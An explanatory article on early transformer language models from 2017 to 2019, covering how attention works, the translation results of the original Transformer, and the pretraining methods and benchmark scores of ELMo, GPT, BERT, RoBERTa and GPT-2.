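# Early transformer language models, 2017 to 2019: from the Transformer to GPT-2

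## How the Transformer works and why it replaced recurrent networks

Eight researchers working at Google published the Transformer, a neural network design for machine translation, in June 2017. By the end of 2019, most of the leading language models were based on it, including OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 and Google's BERT. Over the same period, research on language software moved from networks built for one task to large networks that first learned from unlabelled text.

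### Language models and recurrent networks

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the tokens before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the text is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a good model gives "blue" a high probability of coming next and "refrigerator" almost none. The model computes these probabilities from adjustable values called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

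Researchers commonly score a language model by its perplexity on text it was not trained on. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Many papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it the loss.

Until 2017 the usual network for this work was recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores a summary of what it has read as a vector (a list of numbers). It computes each new summary from the previous one and the incoming token. The standard kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its gates control what the summary keeps and drops.

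This recurrent design is slow to train. The hundredth summary depends on the ninety-ninth, so the steps have to run in order, while graphics processors (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once. Processing several sentences in parallel helps, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer, notes that memory limits how many long sentences a machine can process this way. The design also makes it hard to learn connections between distant words. To connect a verb with a subject 30 tokens earlier, information has to survive 30 updates of a fixed-size vector, and during training the correction has to travel back through the same 30 steps.

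Attention already offered a partial remedy. It lets each position take a weighted average of information from other positions, and translation systems used it to give the part that wrote the translation direct access to every word of the source sentence. Nearly all of these systems combined attention with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention.

### Inside the Transformer

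The network first uses a learned table to turn each token into a vector of 512 numbers. Attention computes weighted averages, which don't depend on the order of their terms, so attention alone would ignore word order. The Transformer therefore adds a position vector to each token's vector. The position vector consists of sines and cosines of many different wavelengths and depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors, with nearly identical results. They kept the sinusoids because they might work on sentences longer than any in training.

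Each attention layer then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at this position, the key what information this position has to offer, and the value the information itself. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). A high score means a good match. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

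$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key.

If $d_k = 4$ and one token's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which normalize to weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the weights would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the second and third tokens would contribute much less.

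The difference is mild with four dimensions but grows with more. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d_k}$. In the 2017 network $d_k$ was 64, so the typical size was 8. A key whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces that to about 2.7 times. Extreme weights are bad for training because small changes in the scores then hardly change the weights, which leaves the training algorithm almost no signal for adjusting the parameters. Vaswani and colleagues offered this explanation as a suspicion, based on an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than a rival form of attention when $d_k$ was large.

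A verb may need information from both its subject and its object, but a single weighted average would blend the two. So each layer runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and uses vectors of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and uses another matrix to mix them. Because the heads are narrow, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

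A feed-forward layer follows attention and works on each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. After each of these two steps, the network adds the step's input to its output and rescales the sum, which helps when many layers are stacked.

The translation system has two stacks of six such layers. The encoder takes in the source sentence, where every position can attend to every other. The decoder generates the translation, and each of its layers has an extra attention step that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. The decoder also has a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the token's weight is exactly zero. The mask allows fast training. The correct translation is already known during training, so the decoder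 can predict all of its tokens in one pass, each using only the tokens before it. In use, it still has to generate one token at a time.

### The cost of attention

Self-attention connects any two tokens in one step, and a layer handles all positions at once. But the layer scores every token against every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues put the work of an attention layer at the order of $n^2 d$ for $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, against $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less computation when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. With $d = 512$, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence, ignoring constant factors. A 5,000-token document takes 12.8 billion with attention and 1.3 billion with recurrence. This growth was a minor drawback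 in 2017, when the task was translating sentences.

Whether attention can be computed in less than quadratic time is again an open question. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that this is hard to do without losing accuracy, but the proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. OpenAI has since published a preprint with an algorithm for such problems that, as *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) notes, is fast enough to refute the hypothesis, so the proof no longer settles the question. The algorithm does not provide a fast way to compute attention, and according to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), quadratic running time still restricts work with whole documents and code repositories. One known bound for near-exact attention, about $n^{2-1/d}$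 steps, saves little at $d = 64$, where the exponent is 1.98.

### The translation experiment

Translation researchers measured quality with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a professional's translation of the same text, and penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

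Vaswani and colleagues trained on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs from a standard 2014 dataset. They built a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million. The big model scored 28.4 on the test set after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. Their own comparison with earlier systems, with cost in FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), includes these figures:

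| System | BLEU, English to German | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GNMT, several models combined | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model beat every earlier English-to-German system, including ensembles, after 12 hours of training and with about a third of the compute used for a single ConvS2S model. The big model used as much compute as a single GNMT model. On English to French, it scored 41.8 (the paper's running text gives 41.0) with less than a quarter of the compute listed for any earlier system, but the base model scored only 38.1, below the earlier systems. The compute figures are rough estimates because Vaswani and colleagues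 multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. They therefore reflect machine time, not a count of the operations each design needs.

"Attention Is All You Need" also reports tests of variants of the base model on a separate development set. With the amount of computation held constant, a model with one attention head scored 24.9 and one with eight scored 25.8. Sixteen heads did no better than eight, and thirty-two scored 25.4. Reducing each stack from six layers to two lowered the score more, to 23.7.

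### The case for recurrence

The Transformer was introduced together with a set of training techniques that the older systems in the table had not used. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper with two of the Transformer's inventors among its co-authors, made the comparison much fairer. It rebuilt GNMT, the recurrent translator, with a deeper two-way encoder, several attention heads and the newer training methods. The rebuilt system scored 28.49 from English to German, up from GNMT's 24.67. The big Transformer scored 27.94 in the same setup, with almost the same number of parameters. A good part of the Transformer's lead in 2017 was evidently not due to dropping recurrence.

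The big Transformer trained faster on each GPU, processing 50 examples per second against 30 for the improved LSTM system. Chen and colleagues trained the LSTM system in 40 hours, compared with 48 for the Transformer, but they used 32 GPUs instead of 16. The LSTM system therefore took 1,280 GPU-hours and the Transformer 768.

Another objection concerned grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, found that LSTMs were slightly but consistently more accurate than Transformers on such sentences, and that their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb. This counts against the argument that Transformers handle distance better because every earlier word is one step away. On an artificial logical language, the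 two did equally well when trained on formulas of all lengths, but LSTMs did better when tested on formulas longer than those in training. Tran and colleagues suggested that having to compress the earlier words into one vector forces an LSTM to learn the structure of the sentence.

Garg (2019), in *Multiresolution Transformer Networks*, replied that recurrence was not essential for hierarchical structure, citing attention models that beat recurrent ones at suggesting search queries. That is fairly indirect evidence about grammar. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) offers more direct evidence. In its experiments on nested structures, a Transformer needed less memory than an LSTM to reach high accuracy. The networks of Tran and colleagues were also small, with two to four layers and at most 512 hidden units, and size turned out to matter a great deal.

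### What happens at larger scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, in 1,024-token stretches, and compared them at equal parameter counts. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the Transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. One would expect this if the weakness of recurrent networks is in carrying information over long distances. OpenAI's 2018 comparison of GPT with an LSTM version had also favoured the Transformer.

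Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that an LSTM needs more compute than a Transformer to reach the same performance, and that the ratio grows as performance improves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a weak level of performance and 29 times as much at a stronger one. Extrapolating their curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The ratio grows because each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's reducible loss (the part above an estimated floor that no model can beat) by about 19%, compared with about 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer in this comparison has some later refinements, but a version without them improved at nearly the same rate, so the faster improvement seems to come from the original design.

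The direction of this result is more certain than the numbers. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure of 77 is an extrapolation. The LSTMs had a single layer, and Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale them, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably favors the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind later in a text. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in slope. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain from all the algorithmic advances they reviewed, up to 2023, but changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

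If the pattern holds, it partly reconciles the evidence, because small experiments, like those of 2018 on grammar, were run at the scale where the Transformer's advantage is smallest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also infers from this pattern that, with enough compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers could hardly have missed the design for long.

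Recurrence has since returned in another form. Newer recurrent layers update their summary of the text by simpler, linear rules that a GPU can compute in parallel during training, and the computation they need grows only in proportion to the text's length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one such design with standard Transformers over 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The recurrent models reached a lower loss for the same compute across the range tested. Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is not disinterested.

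*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined recurrence and attention. Recurrent layers, which keep a summary of fixed size, are poor at copying and exact recall, while attention is poor at tracking a state through many successive changes, such as the value of a variable in running code. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. It matched a closely comparable Transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code after pretraining, but further training reversed that. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that language models increasingly combine the two kinds of layer, but Merrill and colleagues see no consensus yet that the gains justify the cost and risk of switching.

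## ELMo, GPT and BERT: rival ways to learn from unlabelled text

The 2017 Transformer learned translation from 4.5 million sentence pairs. Few other language tasks had nearly as many labelled examples, meaning texts paired with the correct answer. One standard dataset for recognising paraphrases had about 3,500, and one for deciding whether one text implies another had 2,500. But unlabelled text was plentiful, and in 2018 three research groups published rival ways to use it. Each group first trained a large network to predict words in this text, a step called pretraining, and then used the network for tasks with labelled examples.

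Most systems already used a simple form of pretraining. Methods such as GloVe learn one vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. "Play" therefore has the same vector in a baseball report and a theatre review, and a task model has to learn how words combine from its own labelled examples. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues gave two reasons why it was hard to learn more than word vectors from unlabelled text in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT. It was unclear what a network should predict during pretraining, and researchers had not agreed on how to transfer what it learned to a new task. ELMo, GPT and BERT differ on both points.

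### ELMo: frozen vectors for existing models

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo in February. It is made of LSTMs, not Transformers. One language model runs forwards and predicts each token from the tokens before it, while another runs backwards and predicts each token from those after it. For a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, training maximises

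$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\log P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})+\log P(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big]$$

After pretraining on about 30 million sentences, the parameters are frozen. ELMo then supplies three vectors for each token in a new text: one that depends only on the word's spelling, and one from each of its two LSTM layers, with the forward and backward halves joined. A separate task model receives a mixture of the three,

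$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\,(s_0h_{k,0}+s_1h_{k,1}+s_2h_{k,2})$$

where the weights $s_j$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The task model learns these four numbers from labelled examples, together with its own parameters. A mixture makes sense because the layers differ somewhat in content. The first LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%), and the second was better for telling apart the senses of a word (69.0 against 67.4).

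Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing model for each of six tasks and set a new record on all of them:

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Labelling who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Linking mentions of the same person or thing | 67.2 | 70.4 |
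| Finding names | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 51.4 | 54.7 |

The SNLI and sentiment scores are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong answers.

The best argument for this design is that a team could keep the specialised model it already had. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. In the who-did-what task, a model trained with ELMo on 1% of the training data did about as well as one trained without it on 10%. In most cases, Peters and colleagues trained ELMo further on the task's own text, without the labels, before freezing its parameters.

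### GPT: one network for every task

ELMo still needed a separate model for each task. OpenAI's GPT, from June 2018, did away with most of that. Its pretraining objective is the forward half of ELMo's, with a Transformer decoder in place of the LSTM:

$$L_1=\sum_i\log P(u_i\mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1})$$

Here $u_i$ is a token and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can use. The decoder has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained it on over 7,000 unpublished books in stretches of 512 tokens. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so ELMo had no long passages to learn from.

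The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on labelled examples and changes all of the network's parameters. For an example with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and label $y$, the new objective is $L_2=\sum\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_m)$, summed over the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues also kept the old objective at half weight, which gives $L_3=L_2+0.5\,L_1$. Fine-tuning adds only an output layer and the vectors for a few marker tokens as new parameters.

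GPT takes sequences of tokens as input, so every task has to be converted into that form. Suppose a reading test has a passage about a girl who misses her bus, the question "Why was she late?" and four possible answers. GPT's input is then four sequences, each containing the passage, the question, a delimiter token and one of the answers. The network processes them separately, the output layer turns the final vector of each into a score, and a softmax converts the four scores into probabilities. If the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, the input is the first sentence, a delimiter and the second. If the task is to judge how similar two sentences are, the sentences have no natural order, so the network processes both orders separately and adds the two final vectors before the output layer.

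GPT set records on 9 of the 12 datasets tested. It raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on English exams from Chinese schools. GPT did badly on RTE, the dataset of 2,500 implication examples mentioned above, where it scored 56.0% and an LSTM trained on several tasks scored 61.7%. RTE has two possible answers, so 56% is not much better than guessing.

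Radford and colleagues also tried the network on a few tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. They suggested that a network learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text, an idea OpenAI pursued much further with GPT-2.

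### BERT: prediction from both sides

In *BERT*, a Google paper from October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues objected to the left-to-right rule. A decoder's vector for a word contains nothing about the words that follow. This is unavoidable when generating text, but it is a handicap when the whole text is already available. ELMo covers both directions, but its forward and backward models run separately, so no layer in either can combine information from both sides of a word.

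If every position could attend to every other with no words hidden, the network could learn to predict each word by copying it. In the first layer, a word's neighbours would take in information about it, and in the second layer the word's own position would get that information back. BERT, a Transformer encoder, avoids this by hiding some of the words. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict them from all the text around them.

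In the paper's example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen word is "hairy". In 80% of cases a special mask token replaces it. In 10% a random word does, which might give "my dog is apple", and in the other 10% the word stays as it is. The network has to predict "hairy" each time. The mixture is used because mask tokens never occur in real tasks, and if the chosen words were always masked, the network could do well in training with poor vectors for ordinary words. The mixture made little difference to fine-tuning. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled as implication, contradiction or neither, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with masks only. It mattered more with frozen vectors, where F1 at finding names fell from 94.9 to 94.0 without the mixture.

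BERT has a second objective, next-sentence prediction. Each training input contains two passages. Half the time the second one really follows the first, and half the time it comes from a random place in the training text. The network has to tell which, as practice for tasks that compare two texts. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $\tilde{x}$ the altered text and $s$ the answer to the next-sentence question, training maximises

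$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log P(x_i\mid\tilde{x})+\log P(s\mid\tilde{x})$$

BERT has the disadvantage of learning from only 15% of the tokens in each pass, whereas GPT learns from all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged slightly more slowly but gave better accuracy on MNLI almost from the start.

Google's researchers built BERT-Base, with 110 million parameters to match GPT, and BERT-Large, with 340 million. Pretraining each model took four days, and BERT-Large used 64 of Google's TPU chips. Fine-tuning for any of the tasks took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. The main test was GLUE, a collection of nine sentence-understanding datasets with a public leaderboard, on which BERT-Large scored 80.5 and GPT 72.8. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, a combination of several BERT models trained with some extra data reached an F1 score of 93.2, above the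 human score of 91.2.

### How much pretraining contributed

OpenAI retested GPT with parts of the method removed. Without pretraining, its average score over eight GLUE datasets fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The score for judging how similar two sentences are, with 5,700 labelled examples, fell from 82.0 to 30.9, while the score on MNLI, with 392,000, fell only from 81.8 to 75.7. This fits the idea that pretraining makes up for a shortage of labelled examples, although the score on the small paraphrase dataset fell by just three points.

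Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM gave an average of 69.1. The pretrained LSTM still did much better overall than a Transformer without pretraining, which suggests that pretraining mattered more than the choice of network. But the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer had twelve, so the 5.6-point gap between the two pretrained networks probably overstates the Transformer's advantage. Keeping the language-modelling objective during fine-tuning made little difference to the average, which was 75.0 without it, but seemed to help on the larger datasets.

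Fine-tuning BERT did only slightly better than freezing it on the one task where Devlin and colleagues compared the two, which was finding names in text. Fine-tuning BERT-Base gave an F1 of 96.4, while freezing it and feeding the outputs of its top four layers to a new LSTM gave 96.1. Freezing also has a practical advantage, since a team can calculate the vectors once and then run many experiments on them with little further computation.

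### Two-sided context or more training?

BERT-Base and GPT are the same size and have nearly the same design apart from the attention mask. BERT-Base averaged 79.6 on GLUE and GPT 75.1, excluding one faulty dataset. But BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words and GPT on 800 million, and each of BERT's million training steps used four times as many words as GPT's. Devlin and colleagues also picked the best fine-tuning learning rate for each task, while OpenAI used the same rate for every task.

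To separate these effects, they trained variants of BERT-Base on the same text with the same settings. The scores below come from development sets, which researchers use for checks before the final test:

| Variant | MNLI | Question–answer matching (QNLI) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
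| Also left-to-right, like GPT | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same, with an LSTM added on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in that the second uses masked, two-sided training and the third uses left-to-right training. Left-to-right training lowered scores by about ten points on SQuAD and nine on paraphrases, but by less than two on each of the other tasks. The drop on SQuAD is expected, because the network must predict whether a word starts the answer without information about the words that follow. Adding a two-way LSTM on top recovered most of the SQuAD loss.

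The extra text may not have helped much on MNLI in particular. The left-to-right variant was trained on BERT's larger dataset and scored 82.1, the same as GPT's published result. The comparison is rough because GPT's score comes from the test set.

Model size also affected accuracy. Going from 3 layers to 24, and making the layers wider, raised MNLI accuracy from 77.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy on the small paraphrase dataset rose from 79.8% to 87.8%, which was more surprising because a large network might be expected to overfit so few examples. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help on very small tasks if they have had enough pretraining.

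Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, then showed how much BERT had left on the table. Their team, from Facebook AI and the University of Washington, kept BERT's design and its masked-word objective. They dropped next-sentence prediction, changed the masks each time a text came up, used only full-length sequences and trained in much larger batches. Multiplying batch size by the number of steps gives the approximate amount of training in each run:

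| Model | Text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 |

SQuAD 2.0 is a harder version in which some questions have no answer. The largest gain came without new text, but better settings were not the only cause, because that run also processed three times as many sequences as BERT. Using ten times as much text added only 0.3 points on MNLI at first, and training for longer on that text added another 0.9.

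Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Contrary to Google, they also found that removing next-sentence prediction left scores the same or slightly improved them. Google's test may have removed the objective but still fed the network pairs of unrelated passages, which could explain the difference. RoBERTa scored 88.5 on GLUE, against 88.4 for XLNet, a model newer than BERT whose creators had presented its pretraining objective as an improvement on BERT's. Liu and colleagues therefore questioned how much of the recent progress came from new objectives and designs, and how much from "mundane details" such as dataset size and training time. Their doubt seems justified for comparisons among BERT's successors, but it doesn't undermine the controlled result on two-sided context, where the training was the same.

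### Shortcuts in the test data

BERT's scores were close to human performance on several tests, and in 2019 researchers began to check how it got them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on finding the unstated assumption behind an argument. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system must choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT-Large got 77% right in the best of 20 runs, three points below the score of people without training in the task.

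BERT got 71% in its best run when the input contained only the two candidate assumptions, without the argument. The wording of the assumptions contained cues to the correct answer. When "not" appeared in only one of them, for example, that one was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that the cues no longer favoured either answer. BERT's best result fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is hard to dispute for this dataset, but it had just 1,210 training examples, full of usable cues, so the experiment doesn't establish what BERT could learn from better data.

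MNLI is more than 300 times larger, and it had a similar problem. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. They built a test called HANS around three versions of this shortcut:

- Any rearrangement of the words follows. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor".
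- Any unbroken run of words follows. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- Any complete clause follows. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

They tested BERT-Base and three older models, all trained on MNLI. On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly below 10%, far worse than guessing. BERT did best overall but still scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists averaged 97%.

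McCoy and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the training data. MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. BERT does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, so it evidently has some information about which word is the subject, but fine-tuning on MNLI did little to make it use that information. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT did very well on the test and improved on a different set of sentences about comparisons, but it did not always generalise to kinds of sentence they had held back from training.

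Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) partly defended pretraining in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. The shortcut works on half of the pairs in HANS, so a model that always follows it scores 50%. BERT-Base scored 49.9% without pretraining and 53.8% in the original study. Fine-tuning for longer raised that to 62.5%, even though accuracy on MNLI had stopped improving after about three passes through the data. BERT-Large reached 71.4% and RoBERTa-Large 77.1%.

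The improvement depended on the few counterexamples in MNLI. Tu and colleagues removed the non-implication pairs with the most overlapping words, up to 6.4% of the training data, and the accuracy of most of the pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. On a paraphrase test with longer and more complicated sentences, pretraining helped little or not at all: BERT-Base scored 36.1% with it and 40.6% without. Pretraining seems to have made the networks much better at learning from rare examples, but they did not learn the right rule when such examples were missing or too few.

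### Encoders and decoders since

For years nobody could compare BERT's approach with GPT's cleanly at a larger scale, because the available models differed in size, data and training. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their attention pattern and training objective.

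The old division between encoders and decoders held up. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Encoders also did better at retrieval, finding the documents relevant to a query. Decoders did better on average at generative tasks, although at 400 million parameters the encoder was better at one of these tasks, answering multiple-choice science questions.

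Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens. The converted decoders nearly caught up at retrieval (41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters) but barely improved on MNLI. The converted encoders fell further behind real decoders at generation as size increased, trailing by more than six points at 1 billion parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, working at the same time, found that starting with GPT's objective and switching to BERT's was better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues think the results differ because the other team pretrained on only 100 billion tokens, and left-to-right training learns more from limited text because it gets a signal from every token.

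BERT-Base was still downloaded 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, mostly because small encoders remain useful for classification and search. By then, research on new models had largely moved to decoders because they generate text well and can often attempt a task without fine-tuning.

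## GPT-2, the growth of training compute and the forecasts of the time

GPT and BERT needed training on labelled examples before they could do most tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a larger version of GPT, in February 2019 and tested it without that training. Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a good enough predictor of web text learns to do tasks because the web is full of people demonstrating them. They checked this with zero-shot tests, in which the model's parameters stay fixed and its only guidance on the task is the text in its input.

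### Why prediction might teach tasks

A system built for one task learns $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$, the probability of each output given the input. A system built for many tasks needs $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$, because the same English paragraph might need to be translated or summarized. Words can specify the task. A translation example can be a single string made up of the words "translate to french", an English text and its French version. A language model has to predict the French in order to predict this string well.

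When an English text and its French translation are written as one string, a translation system's loss covers only the French tokens, while a language model's loss covers every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the French ones as well as possible, so an ideal language model would also be an ideal translator of these examples. Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting". In early experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

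OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web text rather than a collection of labelled datasets because the collection would have to be huge. The two most ambitious earlier projects had trained on 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. If each combination counts as one example of a task, and networks need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, researchers would have to build far more datasets than they could manage. Web text already contains demonstrations of tasks that nobody wrote as training data. For example, a remark that the word "perfume" is "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'" demonstrates translation.

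The argument supports imitation better than it supports accuracy. Where most web pages repeat a mistake, the best prediction is the mistake.

### WebText and the four models

Large web scrapes existed already, but much of their text was unintelligible. OpenAI instead collected the pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of net approval. This gave 45 million links. Removing duplicates and cleaning the text left slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 GB, which OpenAI called WebText. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it.

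GPT-2 splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which OpenAI built by starting with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merging common sequences. The model can therefore assign a probability to any string, unlike earlier models with fixed word lists, so OpenAI could test it on datasets prepared for other models.

The network is a Transformer decoder much like GPT's, with twice the context (1,024 tokens) and some changes to make deep stacks easier to train. OpenAI trained four sizes, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest matches GPT in size, and the second matches BERT-Large. The largest, which the paper calls GPT-2, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. All four underfitted WebText, meaning their predictions were still improving when training stopped.

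### What GPT-2 could do without task training

The first tests were of language modelling itself, on text from other sources. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight datasets, although many of the earlier models had trained on text from the same dataset. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Earlier best | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (perplexity) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
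| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns (accuracy, %) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

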